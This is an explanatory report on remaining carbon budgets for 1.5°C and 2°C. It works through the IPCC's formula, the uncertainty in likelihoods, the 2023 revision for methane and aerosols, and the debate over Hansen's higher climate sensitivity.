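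Studies published since the Fifth Assessment have put the central value of TCRE anywhere from 0.30°C to 0.52°C per 1,000 GtCO2. With the IPCC's other inputs unchanged, those two values would give budgets for 1.5°C of about 880 and 410 GtCO2. The studies disagree partly because they measure global temperature in different ways and assume different climate sensitivities. Canadell and colleagues therefore preferred to build TCRE from its two components. The World Climate Research Programme is preparing a new assessment of TCRE and the ZEC in time for the next IPCC report.

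For the Earth system feedbacks, Canadell and colleagues subtract 26 GtCO2 per degree of further warming, with an uncertainty of 97 GtCO2 either way. The uncertainty is nearly four times the estimate, so these feedbacks could increase the budget instead of reducing it. For permafrost alone, all the models project a release, ranging from 14 to 175 GtCO2 per degree. The net figure is lower and less certain because it combines permafrost with other processes, some of which work in the opposite direction. The formula counts some feedbacks in other terms. Changes in how long methane lasts in the air, for example, are part of the non-CO2 term.

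The recent emissions term counts the CO2 emitted between the middle of the reference decade and the start date of the budget. An average over 2010–2019 describes conditions around the middle of the decade, so the count starts at the beginning of 2015. From then until the end of 2019, people emitted 210 GtCO2, give or take about 20.

### The sum for 1.5°C

With these inputs, the calculation for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C fits on a sheet of paper:

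| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 1.50°C |
| Minus warming to 2010–2019 | 1.07°C |
| Minus future non-CO2 warming | 0.10°C |
| Minus ZEC | 0.00°C |
| Warming left for CO2 | 0.33°C |
| Divided by 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2 | 733 GtCO2 |
| Minus feedbacks (26 × 0.43) | 11 GtCO2 |
| Minus emissions 2015–2019 | 210 GtCO2 |
| Remaining from the start of 2020 | 512 GtCO2 |

The IPCC rounds its budgets to the nearest 50 GtCO2, which gives 500 GtCO2. The feedbacks scale with all 0.43°C of further warming up to the limit, not only the part that CO2 causes.

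Only the non-CO2 figure requires a choice, because Canadell and colleagues report a range for it. Rogelj and colleagues give about 0.1°C for scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C and about 0.2°C for those that limit it to 2°C, and the 2021 reassessment closely matched this earlier relationship. The choice greatly affects the budget, since using 0.2°C in the same sum for 1.5°C would give 290 GtCO2.

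The published budgets also show that this term grows with the temperature limit. Raising the limit from 1.5°C to 2°C increases the even-chance budget by 850 GtCO2. At 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, half a degree of warming from CO2 alone would require about 1,110 GtCO2. Most of the difference is due to other gases and aerosols, which account for about a fifth of the extra half degree.

### What changed after 2018

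The 2018 report gave 580 GtCO2 from the start of 2018 for the same limit, likelihood and temperature measure. Canadell and colleagues attribute about 85 GtCO2 of the decrease to emissions in 2018 and 2019 and about 10 GtCO2 to feedbacks. That leaves 485 GtCO2, which rounds to 500. The central values for TCRE and the ZEC did not change, nor did the estimate of past warming when compared like for like.

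The narrower range for TCRE did not change the 50% budget, but it raised the 67% budget by about 50 GtCO2 for 1.5°C and about 100 GtCO2 for 2°C, because a high TCRE now seemed less likely.

The non-CO2 term did not change either, although almost all of its inputs did. Scientists had updated their estimates of the heating from dozens of gases, of climate sensitivity and of the carbon cycle, and the updates cancelled out. RealClimate (2021), a blog written by climate scientists, called this pure luck. Large changes within a term can therefore go unnoticed, even though splitting the budget into a few terms makes changes between them visible.

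The size of the budget also depends on whether a report subtracts a term or only mentions it. The 2018 report put feedbacks at up to 100 GtCO2 over the century but listed them separately from its main figure of 580 GtCO2. Rogelj and colleagues subtracted them, which left 480 GtCO2. If the IPCC had done the same in 2018, its budget would have appeared to grow slightly by 2021, despite two more years of emissions, because the 2021 report deducted only about 11 GtCO2 for feedbacks at 1.5°C.

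Canadell and colleagues also try to explain the larger increase since the Fifth Assessment. Counting from recent warming instead of from pre-industrial times raised the central budgets by 350 to 450 GtCO2. Replacing the spread among individual models with a formal probability distribution for TCRE lowered them by around 100 GtCO2. Canadell and colleagues could not calculate the effect of the new method for estimating non-CO2 warming, because the older model runs had not separated that warming from the warming caused by CO2.

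### From a likelihood to a number of tonnes

The IPCC published these remaining budgets for policymakers, in GtCO2 from the start of 2020:

| Limit | Further warming after 2010–2019 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.43°C | 900 | 650 | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7°C | 0.63°C | 1,450 | 1,050 | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2.0°C | 0.93°C | 2,300 | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

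The percentages are the stated likelihoods of staying within the limit. Forster and colleagues have updated the budgets every year since 2023 using methods based on the Sixth Assessment, and the current figures are much smaller.

The chosen likelihood of staying within the limit enters the formula through TCRE, whose true value is unknown. Canadell and colleagues describe it with a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2. The standard deviation is 0.18°C, half the width of the likely range. To be more confident of staying within the limit, a planner has to assume that each tonne causes more warming, which leaves a smaller budget.

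The 67% budget for 1.5°C uses a higher TCRE. On a bell curve, 67% of the probability is below a point 0.44 standard deviations above the centre, which here is 0.45 + 0.44 × 0.18, or 0.53°C per 1,000 GtCO2. The warming left for CO2 is still 0.33°C, and dividing it by this TCRE gives 623 GtCO2. Subtracting the same 221 GtCO2 for feedbacks and recent emissions leaves 402 GtCO2, which the IPCC rounds to 400. Emitting that amount keeps warming within 1.5°C if TCRE is 0.53°C per 1,000 GtCO2 or lower and the other inputs are right.

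The same steps give the whole row:

| Likelihood | TCRE in the formula (°C per 1,000 GtCO2) | Result (GtCO2) | IPCC figure (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.28 | 958 | 900 |
| 33% | 0.37 | 671 | 650 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 512 | 500 |
| 67% | 0.53 | 402 | 400 |
| 83% | 0.62 | 311 | 300 |

Four of the five results agree after rounding. The 17% result is too high, but setting non-CO2 warming at 0.11°C instead of 0.10°C makes all five agree. This change affects the 17% result most because 0.01°C corresponds to 36 GtCO2 at a TCRE of 0.28°C per 1000 GtCO2, compared with 16 GtCO2 at 0.62°C.

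The budgets are unevenly spaced even though the steps in TCRE are equal, because dividing by a smaller TCRE has a larger effect. Raising the likelihood of staying within the limit from 50% to 83% reduces the budget by 200 GtCO2, almost five years of emissions at the 2015–2019 rate, while lowering the likelihood from 50% to 17% adds 400 GtCO2.

The same quantity of CO2 can also match several combinations of limit and likelihood. Emitting 900 GtCO2 from 2020 onwards gives a 17% chance of staying within 1.5°C, slightly under 50% for 1.7°C and 83% for 2°C. If a government announces a budget of 900 GtCO2 without naming both a limit and a likelihood, readers can't tell how ambitious the budget is.

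The likelihoods depend on two judgements about the distribution. If Canadell and colleagues had kept 0.27°C to 0.63°C as a 5–95% range, the standard deviation would be about 0.11°C, and the 83% budget for 1.5°C would be around 370 GtCO2 instead of 300. Their caution about missing processes therefore reduces the budgets at high likelihoods.

The budgets also depend on the shape of the distribution. Some studies based on observations support a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail towards high values. With the same likely range, its median is about 0.41°C instead of 0.45°C. Canadell and colleagues calculate that using it would raise the 50% budgets by 12% (about 60 GtCO2 for 1.5°C) but the 83% budgets by only 2%. They kept the normal distribution because their own combination of evidence did not support a lognormal one.

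### What the likelihood leaves out

The likelihoods cover uncertainty in TCRE and in the additional Earth system feedbacks. The IPCC gives separate figures for everything else:

| Uncertainty | Size | Effect on the budget (GtCO2) | Included in the likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming to date | 0.8°C to 1.3°C | ±550 | Partly |
| Temperature response to other gases and aerosols | about ±0.1°C | ±220 | Partly |
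| How far people cut those emissions | at least ±0.1°C | ±220 or more | No |
| ZEC | ±0.19°C | ±420 | No |
| CO2 emissions 2015–2019 | ±10% | ±20 | No |

Most of the effects in tonnes are the temperature margin divided by the central TCRE. For the ZEC, 0.19°C divided by 0.45°C per 1000 GtCO2 gives about 420 GtCO2.

The IPCC states that the range for TCRE already captures some of the uncertainty in past warming and in the response to gases other than CO2, but it does not quantify the overlap. The overlap presumably arises because scientists use some of the same observations to estimate past warming and the sensitivity of the climate.

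For 1.5°C, several of these margins are as large as the budget, or nearly as large. If human-induced warming in 2010–2019 was actually 1.3°C, only 0.2°C was left before the limit, and warming from other gases was likely to take up half of that. Canadell and colleagues accept a small probability that the remaining budget for 1.5°C was effectively zero in 2020. The budgets for 2°C have the same margins in tonnes but are much larger, so they are proportionally less uncertain.

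Canadell and colleagues do not combine these uncertainties into one overall probability, first because the errors are not independent. If people have caused more warming than the central estimate, TCRE is probably higher as well, and both would shrink the budget. The second reason is that some entries depend on future choices. Farmers, oil companies and governments will decide how much methane people emit in 2050, and a climate model cannot assign a probability to that decision. Stronger cuts than in the typical scenario could add 220 GtCO2 or more to the budget, and weaker ones could remove as much.

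A rough calculation shows why an "83% budget" does not give an 83% chance of success. If people emit 300 GtCO2 from the start of 2020, adding the 221 GtCO2 for recent emissions and feedbacks brings the total to 521 GtCO2, which causes 0.23°C of warming at the central TCRE. Adding the 1.07°C of warming to date and 0.10°C from other gases and aerosols gives an expected peak of 1.40°C, which is 0.10°C below the 1.5°C limit.

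The uncertainty in TCRE, applied to 521 GtCO2, has a standard deviation of about 0.09°C. The safety margin is about as large, so the likelihood of staying within 1.5°C is roughly 83%. The ZEC adds an uncertainty of 0.19°C, about twice that of TCRE. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of 0.09² + 0.19², or 0.21°C. The safety margin is less than half of that, which lowers the likelihood to about 67%.

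Including the uncertainties in past warming and in the response to other gases in the same way lowers the chance of staying within the limit further, to about 60%. That is probably too low, because TCRE's range already includes part of both uncertainties and much of the ZEC may have happened by the time emissions reach zero. But even with only the ZEC included, the chance is 67%, which means a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit instead of one in six.

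The 50% budgets are much less affected, because errors that make the climate outcome worse are about as likely as errors that make it better. At the other end of the table, including the ZEC raises the chance of staying within 1.5°C after emitting 900 GtCO2 from the stated 17% to about 26%. Accounting for uncertainty that the IPCC leaves out therefore moves every likelihood towards 50%, which is worst for a government that chose a high likelihood in order to be safe.

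Under the same assumptions, with only the ZEC added, such a government would need a budget of about 90 GtCO2 from the start of 2020 for a real 83% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That is a little over two years of emissions. The budget for an even chance would still be about 500 GtCO2.

Rogelj and colleagues rated how well scientists understand each source of uncertainty. They put past warming at medium to high, the ZEC at low and the missing feedbacks at very low. These gaps in understanding matter most over long periods, because permafrost can keep releasing carbon, and the deep ocean can keep warming, for centuries. Canadell and colleagues have medium confidence in using the budgets for warming up to 2100 and very low confidence in using them to hold the temperature steady after that.

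## The 2023 revision for methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols

Future non-CO2 warming depends more on what people will do than any other term in the IPCC's formula does. Scientists have to estimate it by projecting cattle farming, fertiliser use, gas leaks and air pollution several decades ahead. A budget that counts only CO2 is therefore valid only if other emissions roughly follow the assumed path. An extra tenth of a degree of warming from methane would mean that CO2 has to cause a tenth less to stay within the same temperature limit.

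### Warming that air pollution hides

Methane and nitrous oxide trap heat. Forster and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the increase in methane since 1750 added 0.57 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface, and the increase in nitrous oxide added 0.23. The figure for CO2 was 2.37. Aerosols had a cooling effect of 0.96 watts, more than the combined heating from methane and nitrous oxide, although the true value could be from 0.40 to 1.58.

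Most of this cooling comes from sulphate. It forms in the air from sulphur dioxide, which power stations, factories and ships release when they burn coal and heavy oil. Sulphate particles reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter. A coal-fired power station therefore warms the planet with its CO2 and cools it with its sulphur. When the station closes, the sulphate is gone within weeks, but much of the CO2 remains. The warming that the particles had offset then emerges over the following years, an effect climate scientists call unmasking.

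Forster and colleagues estimate that CO2, methane, nitrous oxide and the fluorinated gases used in refrigeration had caused more than 1.6°C of warming by 2025. Net human-induced warming was only 1.37°C that year because aerosols and some smaller influences offset the rest.

In January 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, introduced strict limits on sulphur in fuel, which uncovered some of the warming that aerosols had masked. Sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020, a drop equal to about a tenth of the world's sulphur dioxide emissions in 2019. Falling sulphur emissions from all sources added around 0.1 watts per square metre of radiative forcing between 2020 and 2025, and Forster and colleagues identify the decline in aerosols as the main reason human-induced warming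 has sped up since the 2000s.

### Recalculating the budget with two models

Modellers updated MAGICC after the IPCC had used it to calculate its 2021 budgets. The IPCC noted in its 2022 volume on cutting emissions that the update would lower the 1.5°C budget by about 100 GtCO2, but it did not publish a new table.

Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, redid the calculation using scenarios from the database for the Sixth Assessment Report, the most comprehensive collection available. They ran each scenario through two simplified models, MAGICC and FaIR, once with all human emissions and once with CO2 alone, and took the difference as the non-CO2 warming. They then averaged the two models' results and fitted a curve through the scenarios. Compared with 2010–2019, the other gases and aerosols add about 0.13°C in scenarios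 compatible with 1.5°C and 0.22°C in those compatible with 2°C.

The table shows, in GtCO2, how each step changed the budget for an even chance of staying within the limit. The steps do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Step | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC budget from the start of 2020 | 494 | 1,347 |
| Newer version of MAGICC | −112 | −134 |
| Newer scenarios | −10 | +97 |
| CO2 emissions since the IPCC budget | −117 | −117 |
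| Averaging with FaIR | +59 | −43 |
| Result with the IPCC's method | 314 | 1,148 |
| Changes of method | −67 | +72 |
| Recommended budget | 247 | 1,220 |

Lamboll and colleagues round the 1.5°C budget to 250 GtCO2. Their summary gives the start date as January 2023, but a passage in the main text gives 2022. They deduct 117 GtCO2, which is about three years of emissions, so January 2023 must be right.

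The MAGICC update has a large effect because of aerosols. Modellers had revised the past aerosol emissions used to calibrate the model, and the new version projects more warming as aerosols decline. The extra warming is only about 0.05°C, but it reduced the 1.5°C budget by more than a fifth.

Using FaIR restored about half of that reduction for 1.5°C but lowered the 2°C budget further. The choice of model can change the 1.5°C budget by more than a year of global emissions, even though modellers had calibrated both models to the IPCC's assessment of the climate. In their annual updates, Forster and colleagues deduct around 100 GtCO2 for the revised modelling, which is close to the result for MAGICC alone. They also give a version with both models as a supplementary check.

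The largest change of method for 1.5°C was to count non-CO2 warming in the year when global temperature peaks. The IPCC counts it in the year when net CO2 emissions reach zero. The peak may come in a different year, when the other gases and aerosols generally contribute more warming, and the change removed 37 GtCO2 from the budget. Lamboll and colleagues prefer the new method because peak temperature determines whether the world passes the limit. They accept that the IPCC's method may be justified, since the extra warming is usually temporary and comes before the warming from CO2 has peaked.

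At the 2022 emission rate, the 1.5°C budget would last about six years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line, they would have to reach net zero around 2035. For a 66% likelihood of staying below 2°C, Lamboll and colleagues give a budget of 940 GtCO2, which would allow a straight-line decline to net zero around 2070. For a 90% likelihood, the budget is 500 GtCO2 and the net-zero date is about 2050.

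These likelihoods account for more uncertainty than the IPCC's because Lamboll and colleagues included uncertainty in the ZEC. Leaving it out would hardly change the 50% budget for 1.5°C, but would raise the 66% budget by about 100 GtCO2 and the 90% budget by about 330 GtCO2. If uncertainty in non-CO2 warming is also included, their 1.5°C budgets range from −200 GtCO2 for an 83% likelihood to 830 GtCO2 for a 17% likelihood.

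The zero emissions commitment (ZEC) also had the largest effect of any single factor tested. Warming after net zero would raise the peak temperature, but cooling might come too late to lower it. Counting only this warming, and not the cooling, reduces the budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 123 GtCO2, slightly more than the MAGICC update did.

### The cuts that the budgets assume

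The revised budgets still don't tell a reader which emissions have to fall, or by how much. Rogelj and Lamboll (2024), in *Substantial reductions in non-CO2 greenhouse gas emissions reductions implied by IPCC estimates*, went back to the scenarios and extracted the assumptions. These are the median cuts between 2020 and 2050:

| Emissions | Budget for 1.5°C | Budget for 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Methane, all sources | 51% | 34% |
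| Methane from farming and other land use | 32% | 21% |
| Methane from other sources, mainly fossil fuels | 73% | 51% |
| Nitrous oxide | 22% | 11% |
| Fluorinated gases | 91% | 50% |
| Sulphur dioxide | 78% | 66% |
| Black carbon (soot) | 53% | 49% |

In their 2026 update, Forster and colleagues restate the main assumptions as emissions falling by about 50% for methane, 20% for nitrous oxide and 80% for sulphur dioxide.

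Methane has the greatest effect on the budget. To express this effect in tonnes of CO2, Rogelj and Lamboll use CO2-warming-equivalent emissions, which match a change in the yearly rate of methane emissions with the amount of CO2 that would affect temperature equally. On this measure, the 51% cut has the same effect on temperature by 2050 as removing 275 GtCO2 from the air. If methane emissions stayed at their 2020 level, they would add as much warming as emitting 156 GtCO2, because the climate is still adjusting to earlier increases. The difference between the two paths is 431 GtCO2.

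Subtracting 431 GtCO2 from a 1.5°C budget of 250 GtCO2 makes the budget negative. For 2°C the loss would be 280 GtCO2, because the 2°C budget assumes a smaller cut. Rogelj and Lamboll calculate that if methane fell by only 40% between 2020 and 2040, the 1.5°C budget would be about 60 GtCO2 smaller.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the warming from the loss of aerosols. At 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, the assumed methane cut lowers the temperature by about 0.12°C. Nitrous oxide raises it by about 0.04°C despite the cuts, and fluorinated gases raise it by 0.01°C. Together the three would cool the planet by 0.07°C, yet net non-CO2 warming in the 1.5°C budget is 0.10°C to 0.13°C. Aerosols and smaller influences must therefore add nearly 0.2°C, although this is approximate because the periods do not match exactly. The net term is so sensitive because it is a small difference between two larger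 effects, and a moderate error in either can double it or cancel it.

So far, the world has cut sulphur dioxide emissions, adding to warming, without making the methane cuts that should offset this effect. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell over the past decade about as fast as in the first ten years of scenarios with strong pollution control, according to Forster and colleagues. Methane in the air rose from 1,866 parts per billion in 2019 to 1,936 in 2025, and nitrous oxide rose as well. Some of the methane comes from wetlands, which release more as they warm, but human emissions have also grown.

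### What a tenth of a degree costs

The formula divides the warming left for CO2 by TCRE, so any extra non-CO2 warming lowers the budget in proportion:

**0.1°C ÷ 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2 = 222 GtCO2**

That is a little over five years of CO2 emissions at the 2025 rate. Applied to the even-chance budgets from January 2023, it gives these results in GtCO2:

| Non-CO2 warming compared with the assumption | 1.5°C | 2°C |
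|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C lower | 469 | 1,442 |
| As assumed | 247 | 1,220 |
| 0.1°C higher | 25 | 998 |
| 0.2°C higher | −197 | 776 |

An extra tenth of a degree uses up nine-tenths of the 1.5°C budget but less than a fifth of the 2°C budget.

An error of this size is plausible. Forster and colleagues say that budgets can be around 200 GtCO2 higher or lower depending on how far people cut non-CO2 emissions. At the central TCRE, that corresponds to 0.09°C either way. A difference of 200 GtCO2 is four-fifths of the 1.5°C budget from 2023 and more than the 130 GtCO2 they estimate from the start of 2026.

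Lamboll and colleagues show that such a spread can come from the choice of economic model and social assumptions. Many scenarios in the database belong to one of five storylines about future population, education and urban growth. When the group calculated the 1.5°C budget separately for each available pairing of economic model and storyline, the results ranged from 80 to 490 GtCO2. No model or storyline gave consistently high or low budgets, so an over-represented group of scenarios is less likely to have skewed the average.

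The average hides how non-CO2 emissions behave in any one storyline. In the only model with results for all five storylines, non-CO2 warming hardly changes between scenarios with low peak warming, because even the most ambitious ones include some farming emissions. It then rises quickly once peak warming passes a threshold. This threshold differs between storylines, and averaging them happens to produce an almost straight line. A government that knew which storyline it was in could therefore calculate a noticeably different budget.

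The spread of 200 GtCO2 also isn't a worst case. Rogelj and Lamboll point out that the IPCC's similar figure of 220 GtCO2 describes differences among scenarios that all make stringent cuts. Constant methane emissions fall outside that group and would reduce the budget by 431 GtCO2, about twice the published margin. The range of "250, give or take 200" therefore doesn't cover a failure to cut methane.

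### The choice about farming and air pollution

A government that adopts a 1.5°C budget of 250 GtCO2 also accepts, perhaps unknowingly, that the world will cut methane from farming and land use by about a third and methane from other sources by nearly three-quarters. No parliament voted for this division, which comes from economic models that often apply one price to all greenhouse gases and so make the cheapest cuts first. The objection to a CO2 budget is that it presents a decision about who has to change, such as cattle farmers or gas companies, as a fact about the atmosphere. The assumptions are also not widely known, and *The carbon budget might be smaller than you think* (Rogelj and Lamboll, 2025) says that people who use carbon budgets often understand them poorly.

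The objection is strong for farming. If farm and land-use methane stayed at its 2020 level while everyone else made the assumed cuts, the 1.5°C budget would shrink by roughly 110 GtCO2, based on interpolating between the values that Rogelj and Lamboll report. That is more than two years of global CO2 emissions. Governments may have good reasons to spare farmers, but power stations, steelworks and drivers would then have to cut CO2 faster, a trade-off that is not visible in a budget that mentions only CO2.

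That argument is weaker for air pollution. Much of the sulphur dioxide comes from the same chimneys as the CO2, so a government that closes coal plants also loses the cooling from their sulphur pollution. It could keep that cooling only by letting people go on breathing the pollution. Governments can influence how quickly aerosols decline, but most of the resulting warming comes from ending fossil fuel use, so the budget should include it.

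Rogelj and Lamboll recommend publishing a carbon budget together with its assumptions about other emissions. A full statement would be that the budget from January 2023 is 250 GtCO2 for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, provided that methane emissions fall by half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths between 2020 and 2050. A government that expects smaller methane cuts can then reduce the budget accordingly. Lamboll and colleagues also recommend separate budgets for different non-CO2 pathways, because one central figure cannot be precise for all of them. Another option is a single budget for all emissions, converted into equivalent amounts of CO2, but Rogelj and Lamboll object that this makes it hard to see how much each gas has to fall.

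Stating the conditions answers the charge of concealment and takes almost no effort, but it doesn't settle who should make the cuts. The conditions are also global, so even if a country keeps to its share of the CO2 budget, the world can still pass 1.5°C because methane emissions elsewhere did not fall. PBL's *Achieving the Paris climate goals critically depends on reducing non-CO2 greenhouse gases* summarises a study by researchers at several European institutes, which found that uncertainty about cuts in non-CO2 emissions affects not just the size of the budget but also the cost of climate policy and whether the Paris goals are feasible at all.

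Showing the trade-off could tempt governments to cut methane so that they can emit more CO2. *Why addressing methane emissions is a non-negotiable part of effective climate policy* (2024) argues against this because stopping warming at any level still requires at least net-zero CO2 emissions. Halving methane emissions by 2050 instead of keeping them constant would allow an extra 431 GtCO2 within the 1.5°C limit, but the world would emit that much in about ten years at the 2025 rate.

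## Budgets if the climate responds more strongly than the IPCC assessed

Governments can influence methane and aerosol emissions, but not how strongly the climate responds to CO2. The IPCC's central budgets assume a TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2, no further warming once CO2 emissions stop, and only a small release of carbon from permafrost and other natural stores. Some climate scientists consider at least one of these assumptions too optimistic.

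### From climate sensitivity to warming per tonne

The debate about a stronger response mostly concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity, which does not appear in the budget formula but affects the budget through the transient climate response, one of the components of TCRE. A simple heat balance gives a rough estimate of this effect.

Doubling CO2 adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. A warmer surface radiates more heat to space, and warming stops once this extra loss reaches 4 watts. If that takes 3°C, each degree of warming accounts for 1.33 watts. In the meantime, the ocean also draws heat away from the surface. To arrive at the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8°C for the transient climate response, the ocean has to take up about 0.89 watts per degree:

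**4 ÷ (1.33 + 0.89) = 1.8°C**

If sensitivity were 4.5°C, each degree would send only 0.89 watts to space. With the same heat uptake by the ocean, the transient response would be:

**4 ÷ (0.89 + 0.89) = 2.25°C**

Raising the sensitivity by half therefore raises the transient response by only a quarter. Much of the remaining warming would take centuries to appear. TCRE would also rise by a quarter, to about 0.56°C per 1,000 GtCO2, with these effects on the even-chance budgets, in GtCO2:

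| Budget | Sensitivity 3°C | Sensitivity 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, from 2020 | 510 | 370 |
| 2°C, from 2020 | 1,350 | 1,030 |
| 1.5°C, from 2026 | 130 | 60 |

The budgets shrink by more than a fifth because the CO2 people emitted between the reference decade and the start date would also have caused more warming. For 1.5°C, that CO2 now exceeds the remaining budget, so the latest budget falls by about half.

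However, observed warming limits how high TCRE can be. By the end of 2025 people had emitted about 2,640 GtCO2 and caused 1.37°C of warming. CO2 contributed 2.37 watts of heating per square metre, while the net figure for all human influences was 3.10 watts, according to *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026), a summary graphic for the annual update by Forster and colleagues. If CO2 caused the same share of the warming as of the heating, 76%, then TCRE is:

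**1.37°C × 0.76 ÷ 2,640 GtCO2 = 0.40°C per 1,000 GtCO2**

This shortcut ignores delays in the response. In 2021, Damon Matthews and colleagues made a more careful estimate from the same kinds of evidence. In a guest post on Carbon Brief, they give 0.44°C, with a 5–95% range of 0.32°C to 0.62°C. A value of 0.56°C is inside that range but well above the middle.

The main weakness in this argument is the uncertainty about how much aerosols cool the climate. If their cooling effect were at the top of the published range, 1.58 watts, the net heating would be 2.48 watts, CO2 would account for almost all of it, and the same calculation would give a TCRE of 0.50°C. At the bottom of the range, 0.40 watts, it would give 0.34°C. The estimate is higher with stronger aerosol cooling because that cooling would have offset more of the warming caused by CO2, keeping it out of the thermometer record.

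### Hansen's argument from ship pollution

James Hansen, a former director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, thinks that aerosols have hidden more warming than the IPCC assessed. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, Hansen, Kharecha, Sato and colleagues (2025) start from the jump in global temperature of more than 0.4°C in two years. The twelve-month average peaked in August 2024 at 1.6°C above the 1880–1920 level. A weak El Niño contributed, but by their estimate it explains only half of the jump.

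They attribute most of the other half to the 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel. Ships are the main source of aerosols over the North Pacific and North Atlantic. If ship pollution had been brightening the clouds there, those oceans should have darkened and absorbed more sunlight after 2020. The group found the largest changes in those two regions in satellite measurements of reflected sunlight.

From this, Hansen's group concludes that the IPCC's best estimate understates aerosol cooling. Greenhouse gases must then have caused more warming to produce the measured temperatures, which requires a higher climate sensitivity. The group estimates a sensitivity of about 4.5°C. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, so the group's figure is above the IPCC's likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C but within its very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

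The heat balance also shows how much aerosol cooling such a sensitivity would require. The Earth currently absorbs about 1.12 watts per square metre more than it loses to space. With a sensitivity of 3°C, 1.37°C of warming increases the heat loss by 1.83 watts. Adding the 1.12 watts gives a net heating of 2.95 watts, close to the estimated 3.10. With a sensitivity of 4.5°C, the total is only 2.34 watts. Aerosol cooling would have to be about 1.7 watts to reduce the net heating that far, which is slightly above the published range.

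Less aerosol cooling would be needed to reconcile a high climate sensitivity with the observed warming if the Earth loses more heat to space per degree of warming today than it will later. In many climate models, this heat loss per degree declines as slow-warming regions such as the Southern Ocean catch up. Sensitivity could then be 4.5°C even though the climate has so far responded as if it were lower. But the additional warming would come late, so a budget for this century would change little.

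In 2017, Hansen and colleagues found that observed warming and the measured energy imbalance were consistent with a lower sensitivity, about 3°C. Their new, higher estimate depends heavily on how much clouds have changed since then and on evidence from past climates, which they think should be given more weight alongside current observations.

### Whether the sulphur cuts were large enough

The main difficulty is that the ship effect seems too small to explain half of the temperature jump, or about 0.2°C. With a transient response of 1.8°C to 4 watts of heating, each watt causes 0.45°C of warming, so 0.2°C requires more than 0.4 watts. Even with the higher sensitivity, it requires about 0.36 watts. Forster and colleagues attribute 0.1 watts to falling sulphur emissions from all sources, not only ships, which would explain about 0.05°C, and probably less within so few years.

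Hansen's group can reply that this estimate assumes the weaker effect of pollution on clouds, which they dispute. Scientists calculate that weaker effect from emissions data and from how clouds respond to pollution in climate models, whereas the group infers the effect from satellite measurements of reflected sunlight. But the satellites measure total reflection, and clouds also vary with the weather and ocean temperature, so the group has to estimate how much of the darkening is due to cleaner ship fuel.

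Natural variation may explain more of the jump than the group allows. Forster and colleagues estimate that global temperature was 0.06°C below the human-induced level in 2022 and 0.15°C above it in 2024, which implies that natural swings added about 0.2°C between the two years. Hansen's 0.4°C is not exactly comparable, because it runs to the peak of a twelve-month average rather than to a calendar year, but this estimate still leaves much less of the jump to attribute to shipping.

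Hansen's group also predicted that, because cleaner shipping is permanent, global temperature would not fall much below 1.5°C when the Pacific moved into La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and would stay near or above that level for the next few years. In 2025 it was 1.39°C above the 1850–1900 average, a slightly different baseline from theirs. Forster and colleagues consider this normal for the current level of human-induced warming, given a weak La Niña. The result fits the conventional account without any extra ship effect, but one year about 0.1°C below 1.5°C is not enough to refute the prediction.

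One reply to the paper, Climate Uncensored's *Has Global Warming Accelerated*, treats the dispute as an ordinary scientific disagreement, in which researchers with good data reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions and interpret incomplete datasets differently. That seems fair here, because there were no satellite measurements of cloud brightness in 1850, and estimates of the total cooling since then depend on reconstructed emissions and models. The reconstructions are still changing. Chris Jones, who reviewed the 2026 update by Forster and colleagues, noted that the aerosol data for the newest generation of climate models differ from the previous set, and that a revised aerosol history would change the estimated cooling.

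### The Earth's growing energy imbalance

The Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it loses to space. About 91% of the surplus goes into the ocean, so scientists can estimate the imbalance from ocean temperatures at different depths and check the estimate against satellite measurements. The imbalance indicates how much more the Earth will warm if the heating stays the same, and it is growing faster than expected.

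Forster and colleagues estimate that Earth's energy imbalance averaged 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 and 1.04 watts in 2006–2025. The average for 2013–2025 was 1.12 watts, about 40% higher than the Sixth Assessment's estimate of 0.79 watts for 2006–2018. Part of this increase comes from better data, which raised the estimate for 2006–2018 to 0.87 watts. Measured from that updated figure, the increase is 0.25 watts, or just under 30%.

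A growing imbalance is not surprising in itself, because human influences are heating the planet more strongly than before. The net heating rose by 0.38 watts between 2019 and 2025. Some of that should have gone straight back to space, since the planet also became warmer. Human-induced warming increased by 0.17°C between the decades 2010–2019 and 2016–2025, so the heat balance above gives a rough idea of what to expect:

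| | Increase in watts per square metre |
|---|---|
| Net heating from human influences | 0.38 |
| Expected imbalance, sensitivity 3°C | 0.15 |
| Expected imbalance, sensitivity 4.5°C | 0.23 |
| Estimated imbalance, against the Sixth Assessment figure | 0.33 |
| Estimated imbalance, using current data for both periods | 0.25 |

A sensitivity of 4.5°C would explain less than half of the unexpected increase when measured against the Sixth Assessment figure, but most of it when current data are used for both periods. The second result is only weak support for Hansen. The published uncertainty range for the 0.33-watt increase is 0.0 to 0.65 watts, which includes every figure in the table, and the periods for heating, warming and imbalance do not match exactly.

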